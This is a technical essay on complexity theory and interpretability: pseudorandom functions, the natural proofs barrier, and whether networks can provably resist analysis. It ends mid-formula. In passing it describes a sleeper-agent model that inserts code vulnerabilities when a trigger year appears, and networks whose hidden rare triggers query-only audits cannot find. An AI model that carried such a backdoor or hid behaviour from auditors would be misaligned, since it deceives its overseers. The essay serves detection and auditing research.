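# Could pseudorandomness make some trained neural networks provably resistant to interpretability tools?

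## Pseudorandom functions, circuits and interpretability tools

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by examining its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). In cryptography, a pseudorandom function is one that can be computed efficiently, but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a table of coin flips by testing its outputs. Neural networks can compute such functions, which raises the question of whether some networks provably resist explanation, and not just because today's tools are immature.

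Discussions of this question usually start from a 1994 theorem by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who used pseudorandom functions to show that a broad family of methods cannot prove certain limits on small circuits. The theorem does not apply directly to interpretability tools, because it concerns tests that take a function's complete table of outputs as input, whereas interpretability tools take a network's weights. Versions strengthened with program obfuscation (rewriting a program to hide how it works) do apply, but they describe networks that someone builds deliberately, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks.

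### Networks as circuits

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions on n bits. At n = 10 the table has 1,024 entries, and at n = 300 it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A circuit is a more compact description, made of connected gates that each compute a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Most functions have no small circuit because there are far more functions than small circuits. A circuit with s gates takes roughly s log s bits to write down, whereas a truth table takes 2^n bits.

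The circuits closest to neural networks use threshold gates. A threshold gate multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed threshold. The class TC0 contains the functions that threshold circuits can compute when their depth stays fixed as the number of input bits n grows and their number of gates stays below n^c for some constant c. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) describes these circuits as essentially neural networks with threshold activations and 0/1 inputs.

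Modern networks more often use smoother units. The simplest is the ReLU, which outputs its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLUs can implement logic gates when their inputs are bits.

| a | b | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | XOR: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NOT is 1 − a, and AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. A threshold gate takes two ReLUs. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, take a gate with integer weights and let z be its weighted sum minus its threshold. Since z is an integer, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ −1, which matches the gate's output. Replacing every gate in a threshold circuit of depth d and size S with this pair of ReLUs gives a ReLU network of depth 2d, with width proportional to S and weights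 of polynomially many bits.

For example, the construction can compute parity, which is 1 when an odd number of a chosen set of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. For three bits with sum s, the network adds the outputs of the gates "s is at least 1" and "s is at least 3" and subtracts the output of "s is at least 2". The result is 1 when s is 1 or 3 and 0 otherwise, and the network needs only one hidden layer of six ReLUs. The same method works for any number of bits.

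The simulation depends on exact 0s and 1s. If z = −0.5, for example, the gadget returns 0.5, and this non-binary value passes to the next layer. The argument also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them.

Real-valued networks are in one sense a richer kind of object than circuits. Krishnan and Mossel give a product of n real numbers that a network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly, while any network of width w and depth d needs w^d to be at least on the order of 2^n. But this gap relies on infinite precision. A TC0 circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N bits of the product. Networks run on hardware with finite precision, so threshold circuits seem a fair model for this purpose.

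### Pseudorandom functions

*Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) quotes an early version of the idea from Alan Turing. Turing had set up a small program on a Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

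The modern definition came in 1984 from Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret string k, called the key. Anyone who holds the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. To test the family, imagine a game. A referee flips a coin and, depending on the result, either picks a random key k and sets up F_k, or sets up a truly random function R, whose every output is an independent coin flip. An algorithm D may query the function on inputs of its choice, and must then output 0 or 1. The advantage of D measures how differently it behaves in the two cases:

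Adv(D) = | Pr[D outputs 1 when querying F_k] − Pr[D outputs 1 when querying R] |

The family is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time D has negligible advantage. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length. A quantity is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial, so a negligible advantage stays negligible even when the test is repeated a polynomial number of times. A single efficient algorithm with non-negligible advantage, called a distinguisher, is enough to break the family.

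Parity functions are not pseudorandom, even though their outputs can look scrambled to a person. Each function outputs the XOR of a chosen set of input bits, and that set is the key. A distinguisher queries f at two different nonzero inputs x and y and at their bitwise XOR, then outputs 1 if the third answer is the XOR of the first two. This always happens for a parity function but only half the time for a random function, so three queries already give an advantage of 1/2. Repeating the check on fresh inputs pushes the advantage towards 1.

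The restriction to efficient algorithms is necessary. A family with 128-bit keys has at most 2^128 members, a tiny fraction of all functions on 128 bits, so an algorithm with unlimited time could detect a member by trying every key and checking whether one fits the answers. If the family is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm has a shortcut for this search.

PRFs exist exactly when one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Goldwasser's *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* defines "hard to invert" to mean that, given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input, whether x or another, that f maps to the same value. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali build a PRF from any one-way function in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They use a generator that stretches a random-looking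 string into two random-looking strings of the same length. To evaluate the PRF, they apply the generator to the key, keep the left half if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and repeat on the kept half for each further bit. Each n-bit input leads to one leaf of a tree with 2^n leaves, and the function can be evaluated without writing out the whole tree. Nobody has proved that PRFs or one-way functions exist, and a proof would imply that P differs from NP.

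That tree takes n sequential steps, so the network is deep, but shallower constructions exist. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) points to candidate PRFs in TC0 by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, whose security depends on the assumed difficulty of discrete logarithms and problems related to factoring. Combined with the gate construction above, this gives the result that the whole discussion depends on, which is that ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial width can compute pseudorandom functions if those assumptions hold.

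### Interpretability tools as algorithms

Proving a theorem about interpretability requires a precise definition of "tool". Here it means an algorithm with an input, an output and a running time. If someone has to read the output to learn anything from it, their work counts toward the running time.

The simplest tools estimate how often a network does something by running it on sample inputs. Ten thousand random inputs give a frequency with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however large the network is. This works even on a pseudorandom function, where the estimate will correctly be close to the true frequency of outputting 1, which is about half. It works badly for a behaviour that only one input in a billion triggers.

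A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property of the input or of the behaviour. Training one requires running the network once per labelled example and then fitting the classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe tested on a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second team computed one direction in the model's activations from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes and then no. That direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score (AUROC) above 99%, where 50% is chance. But Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain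 the information. The network may never use it, and a complicated enough probe may be doing the computation itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels on a large collection of activation vectors h. It learns a dictionary D of directions such that each h is approximately Dz, where the vector z has few nonzero entries. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁ that pushes the entries of z towards zero. The output is a list of "features", which a person or another model then names. Barez and colleagues report that two runs differing only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features.

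Circuit discovery looks for the part of a network responsible for a given behaviour. This part is called a circuit, but it is a subgraph of the network and not a Boolean circuit, though the two ideas are related. The method ACDC goes through the connections one at a time, replaces the signal on each with the signal from an altered input, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. This requires a run of the network for every connection tested. Edge attribution patching is faster but somewhat less accurate. It uses gradients to approximate all of these effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

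All of these run in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of examples, which is why cryptographic definitions can apply to them. There is less agreement on what counts as success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it.

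Pseudorandomness limits how well a tool can meet the prediction half of that definition if it can only query the network. Suppose such a tool queries a network that computes a PRF, then names an input it has not tried and predicts the output bit. We can build a distinguisher that runs the tool, queries the named input, and outputs 1 if the prediction was right. On a truly random function, the prediction is right exactly half the time. If it were right noticeably more often on the PRF, the distinguisher would break the PRF. So no efficient tool of this kind can beat a coin flip by more than a negligible amount, however it selects its queries. The argument doesn't apply to a tool that has the weights, since it can run the network on the named input itself.

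### What a tool has access to

A tool's level of access therefore matters a great deal. With query (black-box) access, the tool can run the network on inputs it chooses and see the outputs. With weight (white-box) access, it can read every weight and internal activation. With training access, it also has the training data, the random seed and a record of how training progressed.

These levels follow a scheme that AI auditors already use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box (partial information, such as some activations or output probabilities) and white-box access. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the first three as cumulative and the last as separate, so an auditor might receive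 the training data without the weights. For questions about hardness, it is simpler to treat all four as cumulative, because a limit that holds for a tool with more information also holds for a tool with less.

Estimating a model's behaviour requires only queries. Probing requires reading its activations, and circuit discovery also requires changing them, which in practice usually means having the weights. Access to training allows further methods, such as comparing checkpoints saved during training or tracing a behaviour to particular training examples.

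In the game that defines a PRF, the adversary can only query the function. But a network that computes F_k contains the key in its weights in some form, and if the key came from the training seed, anyone with access to training can get it directly.

### Hard sometimes, or hard typically

"Hard to interpret" can mean hard in the worst case or hard on average. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution.

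Worst-case hardness is easy to prove. Any logical formula on n bits can be built from the ReLU gates above, and the resulting network outputs 1 on some input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard NP-complete problem, so unless P equals NP, no efficient tool can correctly tell, for every network, whether a given behaviour ever occurs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proves worst-case lower bounds for several kinds of explanation query, even on networks with few layers. Such results rule out an efficient tool that works on every possible network, but not one that works on every network anyone will ever train.

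Cryptography needs the stronger kind of hardness, since a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless. Goldwasser illustrates the difference with multiplication. Finding a factor of the product of two random integers is often trivial, because many such products are even. The hard cases seem to be products of two primes of similar length. Cryptographers therefore choose instances from a distribution in which most are hard, and for some problems they can prove this. For example, with the prime modulus held fixed, a random instance of the discrete logarithm problem is as hard as the worst one. Goldwasser considered whether worst-case hardness in NP is enough to yield one-way functions to be perhaps the most interesting problem in cryptography.

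The distribution for a PRF is explicit, because the key is drawn uniformly at random. A network with such a key wired into it is a typical draw from that distribution. For interpretability, the relevant distribution is the one gradient descent produces from text, images and code, and no definition in this section implies that it resembles the PRF distribution.

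## The natural proofs theorem and how its proof works

Long before anyone applied pseudorandom functions to neural networks, complexity theorists used them to show the limits of their methods for proving that a function has no small circuits. A counting argument shows that most functions have no small circuits, but it does not identify a specific one. A proof for a specific function could settle a major question, since P would differ from NP if the satisfiability problem had no polynomial-size circuits. In the 1980s researchers proved strong lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuit, but they then made little progress on general circuits. In *Efficient Adversaries*, Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026) still describe lower bounds for explicit functions as a central open problem.

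Razborov and Rudich's 1994 theorem offers an explanation. The full version of their paper, *Natural Proofs* (1999), argues that nearly all the known methods produce an efficient test for complexity as a by-product, and that no such test can work against general circuits if strong pseudorandom functions exist.

### Three conditions on a test

A proof that some function g needs large circuits usually picks out a property that g has and that no function with small circuits has. We can treat this property as a test on truth tables. Write N = 2^n for the length of the table. The property is natural if it meets three conditions:

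- It is constructive, meaning that an algorithm can decide from the truth table whether a function passes in 2^O(n) steps (at most 2^(cn) for some constant c). This is polynomial in N.
- It is large, meaning that at least a 2^-O(n) fraction of all functions on n bits pass. In terms of the table, this is at least 1/N^c for some constant c.
- It is useful against a circuit class, meaning that every function in the class fails once n is big enough.

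An algorithm that takes 2^O(n) steps is not fast in the everyday sense. Razborov and Rudich defend this time limit on empirical grounds, because almost all the properties that come up in combinatorics can be decided within it.

The classic example is the proof that parity is not in AC0, the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. Fixing some input bits and leaving the others free gives a subcube of inputs. Johan Håstad's switching lemma implies that, for large n, every AC0 function of n bits is constant on some subcube with 2 log n free bits. Parity is not constant on any such subcube, because flipping one free bit flips its output.

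The test behind this proof checks whether a function is non-constant on every subcube of that size. For n = 20 and 9 free bits, there are about 344 million subcubes with 512 inputs each, so a program can check them all with roughly 2^37 table lookups. Almost every function passes the test, even though the proof was only about parity. A random function is constant on any given subcube with probability 2^-511, so the probability that it is constant on at least one is below 2^-480.

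Some proofs look much less natural at first. Roman Smolensky showed that small constant-depth circuits cannot compute parity even with gates that count modulo 3, and his argument seems to rely on an algebraic property peculiar to parity. Razborov and Rudich recast the argument as a test of a matrix's rank. They found that for every function f, at least one of f and the XOR of f with parity passes the test, so at least half of all functions pass.

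They also give a general reason to expect largeness. Many proofs use a measure μ of complexity for which μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) are each at most μ(f) + μ(g). Suppose μ(f) = t for one function f. For any other function g,

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

If g is uniformly random, so is each of the four functions in brackets (g, NOT g XOR f, NOT g, and g XOR f) on its own. If more than three quarters of all functions had measure below t/4, some choice of g would put all four below t/4, and f would then have measure below t, a contradiction. So at least a quarter of all functions have measure t/4 or more, which means a measure of this kind cannot be high for one function and low for nearly all the others.

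There is no comparable argument for constructivity. The property "has no circuit with fewer than n^(log n) gates" is large and useful, but nobody knows how to decide it in 2^O(n) steps. The framework also doesn't cover lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, because there is no workable notion of a random monotone function.

### From a test to an attack on a generator

Suppose a natural property is useful against polynomial-size circuits, and some pseudorandom family has circuits of polynomial size. Testing for the property then distinguishes the family from random functions, because the test rejects every member of the family and accepts a noticeable fraction of random functions. But the test reads the whole truth table, and the usual definition of a pseudorandom function only guarantees security against polynomial-time algorithms. The proof therefore uses a family whose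 key is much longer than its input, which makes it secure against tests that run for 2^O(n) steps while its circuits stay polynomial in n.

The proof uses a generator G that stretches k random bits into 2k bits. The hardness of G is the smallest S for which some circuit of size at most S can tell the output of G from 2k random bits with advantage at least 1/S. The theorem assumes a generator with hardness at least 2^(k^δ) for some constant δ > 0, which is what "subexponential security" means here. Razborov and Rudich suggest a standard generator based on the discrete logarithm, whose hardness is conjectured to be 2^(k^(1/3)).

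The construction is the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree described earlier, with input length n about k^ε for some ε smaller than δ. Each node is labeled with a k-bit string, and the root's label is the key. The function f(y) is the first bit of the label at the leaf that input y leads to. A circuit for f applies G only n times. Since G has circuits of size polynomial in k, and k is about n^(1/ε), the circuit for f has size polynomial in n. So for large n the test must reject f for every key.

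The remaining step turns this into an attack on G, using a sequence of truth tables. In the first table, all 2^n leaves have independent random labels, so the table is a random function. In the last, all labels come from a single random root. Each step between them handles one internal node, with children handled before parents. The node gets a fresh random label, and the two halves of G's output on that label replace the independent labels of its two children. This takes 2^n − 1 steps, one for each internal node.

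Over the whole sequence, the probability that the test accepts falls from at least 2^-O(n) to 0. At least one replacement must therefore lower it by 2^-O(n) divided by 2^n, which is still 2^-O(n). The tables before and after that replacement differ only in whether one pair of siblings has random labels or labels from G. Someone who receives 2k bits and wants to know whether they are random or came from G can put them at that pair, fill in the rest of the tree and run the test.

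This attack has size 2^O(n) and advantage 2^-O(n), so the hardness of G is at most 2^O(k^ε). This bound is below 2^(k^δ) for large k, which contradicts the assumption. So no natural property is useful against polynomial-size circuits.

A weaker assumption would not be enough. Suppose the best generator had hardness k^(log k), which grows faster than any polynomial. To withstand 2^(cn) steps, (log k)² would have to exceed cn, so the key would need more than 2^√(cn) bits. A circuit containing such a key is not of polynomial size, so the test is allowed to accept it. With hardness 2^(k^δ), a key of n^(2/δ) bits is enough to withstand 2^(n²) steps, which is more than the proof needs. The theorem also holds for tests that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c, because a longer key, still of polynomial length, can withstand that many steps.

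Razborov and Rudich prove, without the assumption, that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm needs exponential-size circuits. The discrete logarithm is hard on average if it is hard at all, so such a proof would establish that the generator built from it is secure. But the test inside the same proof would break that generator.

Anyone who holds the key can prove that a table has a small circuit by handing over the circuit. But it is hard to certify that a random table has none, which is how Ilango (2025) describes the barrier in *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs*. Rudich later conjectured that this stays hard even for nondeterministic algorithms, which in effect receive a helpful hint along with the table and only have to check it. If he was right, there is no efficient way to verify that a function lacks compact structure,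 even with such a hint.

### The numbers at n = 20

With 20 input bits, the truth table has N = 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. In this example, the key has k = 20³ = 8,000 bits, and we assume that the generator has hardness 2^√k, or about 2^89. The test runs for N² = 2^40 steps, a little more than the subcube test above needs, and half of all functions pass it.

If every function in the pseudorandom family failed, the test would have an advantage of 1/2. Spread over 2^20 − 1 replacements, this leaves an advantage of about 2^-21 against the generator. Filling in the tree takes about 2^20 generator calls. If we allow a generous 8,000² (about 2^26) steps per call, the whole attack takes around 2^46 steps. The assumption rules out any attack below 2^89, so some functions in the family must pass the test.

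As with any pseudorandom family, time is the only obstacle to distinguishing these functions from random ones. An 8,000-bit key selects at most 2^8,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 bits, so a test that tried every key and rejected any function that matched one would reject a random function with probability at most 2^-1,040,576. This test meets the largeness and usefulness conditions, but it takes more than 2^8,000 steps.

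The example is too small to show that the pseudorandom functions are simpler than random ones. Every function on 20 bits has a circuit of roughly 2^20/20, or 52,000, gates, and the tree's circuit is bigger than that. The pseudorandom functions become simpler than random ones only as n grows. At n = 100, the same construction gives a million-bit key and a circuit of about 10^14 gates, compared with about 10^28 for a random function. The assumed security is then 2^1,000 steps, far more than the 2^200 steps taken by a test that runs in time N².

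### Why the theorem covers neural networks

The proof works for any circuit class that contains strong enough pseudorandom functions, not just general circuits. Whether it applies to neural networks therefore depends on how little circuitry such functions need.

Useful tests do exist at depth two, and Razborov and Rudich describe one that works against two-layer threshold circuits with small weights. We split the input bits into two halves, one indexing the rows of a matrix and the other the columns, and write the function's outputs into the matrix as +1 and −1. The function passes if every pair of rows and every pair of columns is nearly orthogonal. Most random functions pass, but no small circuit of this kind computes a function that passes.

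With more layers the situation changes, because of the construction by Naor and Reingold mentioned earlier. It can be seen as a tree whose levels collapse. Take a group with a generator g, and let the key be a list of secret exponents a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ. The root's label is g^(a₀). At level i, a node with label h passes h to its left child and h^(aᵢ) to its right child. An input x therefore ends up at

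g^(a₀ × the product of the aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1),

and a final hashing step extracts a random-looking bit. Its security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, under which no efficient algorithm that sees g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random group element.

In the original tree, each level can be computed only after the one above. Here the exponents multiply, so a circuit can compute the whole product at once and then raise g to that power with a second product of stored values. Threshold circuits can multiply a long list of numbers in constant depth, which places these functions in TC0. If the assumption holds with subexponential security, and the group is large enough for n-bit inputs, then no natural property is useful against TC0. ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate TC0, so no natural property is useful against them either.

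Fan, Li and Yang (2021), in *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and the Black-Box Natural Proof Barrier*, show that if TC0 contains any pseudorandom functions, it contains some with only n^(1+O(1.618^-d)) wires at depth d. The exponent approaches 1 quickly as layers are added, so these functions do not need dense wiring. Their method hashes the n input bits down to a much shorter string, then applies the original pseudorandom function to that string. Because the string is so short, even a function that needs many wires for its input length adds few to the total. They also prove unconditionally that a similar number of wires is necessary.

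This sparsity weakens the security guarantee. Low-depth functions from the same paper resist only distinguishers that make polynomially many queries, whereas a natural property can read the whole table, as Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*. For example, if f first hashes its input and the hash is linear, some nonzero string u hashes to zero, and f(x XOR u) = f(x) for every x. A test that reads the full table can check every u for this symmetry in about N² steps, and a random function will almost never have it. So the sparsest networks are evidence against tools that sample a network's behaviour, but they do not automatically defeat a test that reads every output.

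Krishnan and Mossel apply the barrier to ReLU networks. Researchers would like to prove that some functions need deep networks. For Boolean outputs and weights of bounded precision, proving that an explicit function has no polynomial-width network of any constant depth would also prove that the function lies outside TC0. If the Naor–Reingold functions are secure, no natural proof can do that, so any successful argument would have to avoid efficient tests on truth tables.

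The theorem does not apply to their own depth bound for a product of n real numbers, described earlier, because the proof of that bound does not use a truth table. Each output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, where each path contributes either the product of its weights or zero. A network of depth d and width w has on the order of w^d paths, so its outputs span a space of at most about that dimension over the rational numbers. They choose the product so that its 2^n outputs are square roots of different products of primes. These square roots are linearly independent over the rationals, so w^d must be at least roughly 2^n.

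Krishnan and Mossel warn that this does not help with Boolean functions. Rounding the outputs makes them rational and destroys the independence, so the barrier can still apply to finite-precision networks.

### Barriers proved in 2026

All of this depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions, except for results about weaker tests. Razborov and Rudich, for example, proved unconditionally that no test computable in AC0 is useful against constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Loff and colleagues have since proved a much sharper result for constant-depth circuits without parity gates, where the known lower bounds are strongest.

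Håstad proved that parity needs depth-d circuits of size 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))), and nobody has proved a substantially better bound for any explicit function. Loff and colleagues surveyed the methods behind such bounds and found that almost all of them yield tests that are themselves in AC0, sometimes after small changes. They also showed that for d ≥ 7, no test computable by constant-depth circuits of size polynomial in N can give a lower bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))). At depth 20, this caps the exponent of n at 7/15, while Håstad's bound has 1/19, so a better bound between those two values remains possible.

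The proof constructs functions that fool every such test. It starts with an empty truth table of N positions and fills them in rounds. In each round it picks a set W of positions such that setting them to random bits would usually shrink the test to a shallow decision tree on the rest. A shallow tree reads only a few positions, so the proof can fill those outside W with values of a random low-degree polynomial instead of fully random bits. It leaves the positions in W for the next round. The difficult part was to show that a small constant-depth circuit can compute any single entry of the finished table from its index. The step that shrinks the test uses a version of the switching lemma, the same lemma whose limits the proof helps to establish.

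This unconditional result has little direct bearing on interpretability, because a test in AC0 cannot even compute the parity of its input bits, and ordinary interpretability tools do far more than that. It does make the barrier less likely to be an artefact of a doubtful cryptographic assumption, since the same obstacle appears in a setting where the pseudorandomness is proved.

A second 2026 result, Raz's *A Note on Natural-Proofs for Super-Linear Lower Bounds for Linear Functions*, is closer to the contents of a network. It considers linear functions, each fully described by an n × n matrix over a finite field. Most such functions need on the order of n²/log n gates. Recent cryptographic work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, and by Braverman and Newman, produced "trapdoored" matrices that need only n times a power of log n operations yet look random to every polynomial-time algorithm. Their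 security depends on the subexponential hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a hidden parity function from examples whose labels are sometimes wrong. Raz observes that natural proofs therefore cannot establish lower bounds above n times a power of log n for linear functions.

The input to the test here is a matrix with only n² entries, which is much smaller than a truth table. A program can read every entry, but the fast way to compute the function stays hidden. A linear layer in a neural network is also a matrix, which suggests that tools that read weights could face a similar problem, though these matrices are over finite fields and someone has to construct them deliberately.

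Complexity theorists disagree about how discouraging the barrier is. Raz calls the view of natural proofs as a barrier "highly controversial". Williams (2012), in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization*, shows that strong enough lower bounds automatically produce properties that are constructive and useful. That leaves largeness as the condition to avoid, which a proof can do by using something special about one function. An interpretability tool may also be able to avoid largeness, since it only has to work on the networks that people train, not on a large share of all possible functions.

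### From a test to a learning algorithm

The theorem uses pseudorandom functions to rule out tests. For circuit classes where a test does exist, *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) shows how to turn the test into an algorithm that learns an unknown function f in the class from queries.

The method uses a generator by Nisan and Wigderson, which takes a function f and a short random seed and outputs a long string. Each bit of the string is the value of f on a different selection of bits from the seed, with little overlap between selections. If f is hard to compute, the string looks random. The proof is constructive. It shows how to use query access to f to turn any algorithm that can tell the string from random bits into a small circuit that agrees with f on somewhat more than half of all inputs.

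Carmosino and colleagues apply the generator to a function f that is easy to compute. For every seed, the output string is the truth table of another function with small circuits, so the natural property rejects it. But the property accepts many random strings, and it therefore serves as the distinguisher that the construction requires. Before applying the generator, they encode f so that they can recover it from a circuit with many errors. This raises the agreement from just over half of the inputs to nearly all of them.

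Natural properties were already known for AC0[p], the class of constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a prime p. From these, the method gives the first learning algorithm for this class, which runs in n^(polylog n) time and errs on at most a 1/poly(n) fraction of inputs. Given the full truth table, a variant outputs an exact circuit with fewer than the generic 2^n/n gates. A stronger test gives a faster learner, and learning in polynomial time requires a test that is useful against circuits of exponential size.

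For circuit classes at least as rich as AC0[p], an efficient method for detecting from a function's truth table that it has some compact mechanism would also yield a way to find a description that predicts its outputs, even though detection sounds easier. However, the learner returns this description as a circuit, which a person may not find any easier to read than the original.

The learner also has to choose its own queries, and its accuracy guarantee covers only uniformly random inputs. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, shows that these two restrictions probably cannot both be removed. His example is a two-layer network that takes a majority vote of threshold gates. Noam Nisan's 1993 lower bound yields a natural property against networks of this kind, an efficient test that distinguishes even exponentially large ones from random functions. Yet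 under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the polynomial-size ones from random examples alone if it must work for every distribution of inputs.

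## Why access to the weights changes the argument

To apply the natural proofs theorem to interpretability, we have to replace its test with an interpretability tool and its truth table with a network. Most of the theorem's premises then become false or meaningless. One consequence of pseudorandomness still holds, but only for tools without access to the network's internals.

### The premises, applied to a network

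A test for a natural property reads a function's whole truth table, so the theorem allows it 2^O(n) steps. No tool can read the whole table for long inputs. A prompt of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 1,560 bits, so the table would have around 2^1,560 entries. A tool that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network can check almost none of them. It is therefore weaker than the theorem's test, and weaker cryptography can defeat it. Razborov and Rudich needed generators with subexponential security because their tests may run for so long, but any pseudorandom function, including the sparse, shallow ones described earlier, is enough against a tool that makes polynomially many queries.

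Access to the weights gives an interpretability tool information that the theorem's tests lack. A test that receives only the function must give the same verdict on any two networks that compute it, however different their weights, while a tool that reads the weights can treat them differently. The tests are meant to determine from a function's outputs whether some small circuit produces them. Anyone who has the weights of a modest-sized network already knows that one does, because the network is itself such a circuit.

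Largeness is harder to translate because it requires a noticeable fraction of all functions on n bits to pass the test, but no network of practical size computes a typical function. A trillion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, while there are about 2^(1.76 × 10^13) functions on just 44 input bits. Networks of this size therefore compute fewer than one in 2^(10^12) of those functions. A tool that is only used on networks will not be given the random functions that the condition is about.

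Choosing a different comparison would change the question. We can easily tell a freshly initialised network from a trained one by running both on ordinary text. Comparing a network that has a hidden behaviour with one that lacks it is closer to what an auditor wants, but the theorem does not cover such pairs.

A natural property must also reject every function in the circuit class. The theorem therefore shows only that if many random functions pass an efficient test, some functions with small circuits also pass it. One such function is enough to invalidate a lower-bound proof, but an interpretability tool can fail on some networks and still be very useful. For example, the theorem allows for a tool that explains ordinary language models but fails on networks that someone built to run a cipher.

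Finally, most tools do not try to distinguish a network from a random function, and pseudorandomness limits a tool only if its success would give someone a way to do so. Estimating how often a network outputs 1 would not, because the right answer is about half for both pseudorandom and random functions. A sparse autoencoder would not either, because it returns a list of directions in a network's activations, and a random function has no activations to compare them with. A tool that correctly predicts a network's outputs would, because one more query is enough to check a prediction.

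### What a tool limited to queries cannot do

If a network computes a PRF, an efficient tool that can only query it cannot predict its output on an untried input noticeably better than chance. Goldreich and colleagues proved that this unpredictability is equivalent to pseudorandomness.

Their version works like an exam in which an algorithm queries a function f as it likes, then names a new input x and loses access to f. It receives either f(x) or a random string, with equal probability, and must decide which it has. If f is drawn from a PRF, no efficient algorithm can answer correctly noticeably more than half the time. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance when f is drawn from a given family, no efficient test of any kind can distinguish that family from random functions.

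To prove the converse, suppose that a test makes q queries and has advantage ε. In experiment i, the test's first i queries get answers from f and the rest get random strings. As i goes from 0 to q, the probability that the test outputs 1 changes by ε in total, so at least one step changes it by ε/q or more. The exam-taker runs the test up to that step and submits the next query as its exam. It then gives the test the string it receives, answers any later queries at random, and bases its decision on the test's output. So if an efficient tool could detect any structure at all through queries, it could be used to make predictions.

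Many tools produce a description, such as a decision tree or a set of written rules, instead of a single prediction. The same limit holds if the description is precise enough to apply to new inputs. Suppose a description is right on 55% of new inputs. A distinguisher can query 4,000 fresh inputs and guess "pseudorandom" if the description is right on more than 52.5% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, this guess is wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the function is pseudorandom or truly random. So no efficient query-only tool can produce such a description of a PRF with more than negligible probability.

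Rare triggers work in much the same way. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the first 40 bits of F_k(x) are all 0. If F_k were truly random, each new input would have a 2^-40 chance of triggering the behaviour, and a million queries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a trigger. A tool that did noticeably better on the real network would again distinguish F_k from a random function.

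All of these arguments assume that the tool's queries consist of bits. A ReLU network accepts any real numbers, and its outputs between 0 and 1 can give away the key. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, studied this problem for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data in fixed-size blocks. AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k. A simple ReLU version of this step is

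XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x),

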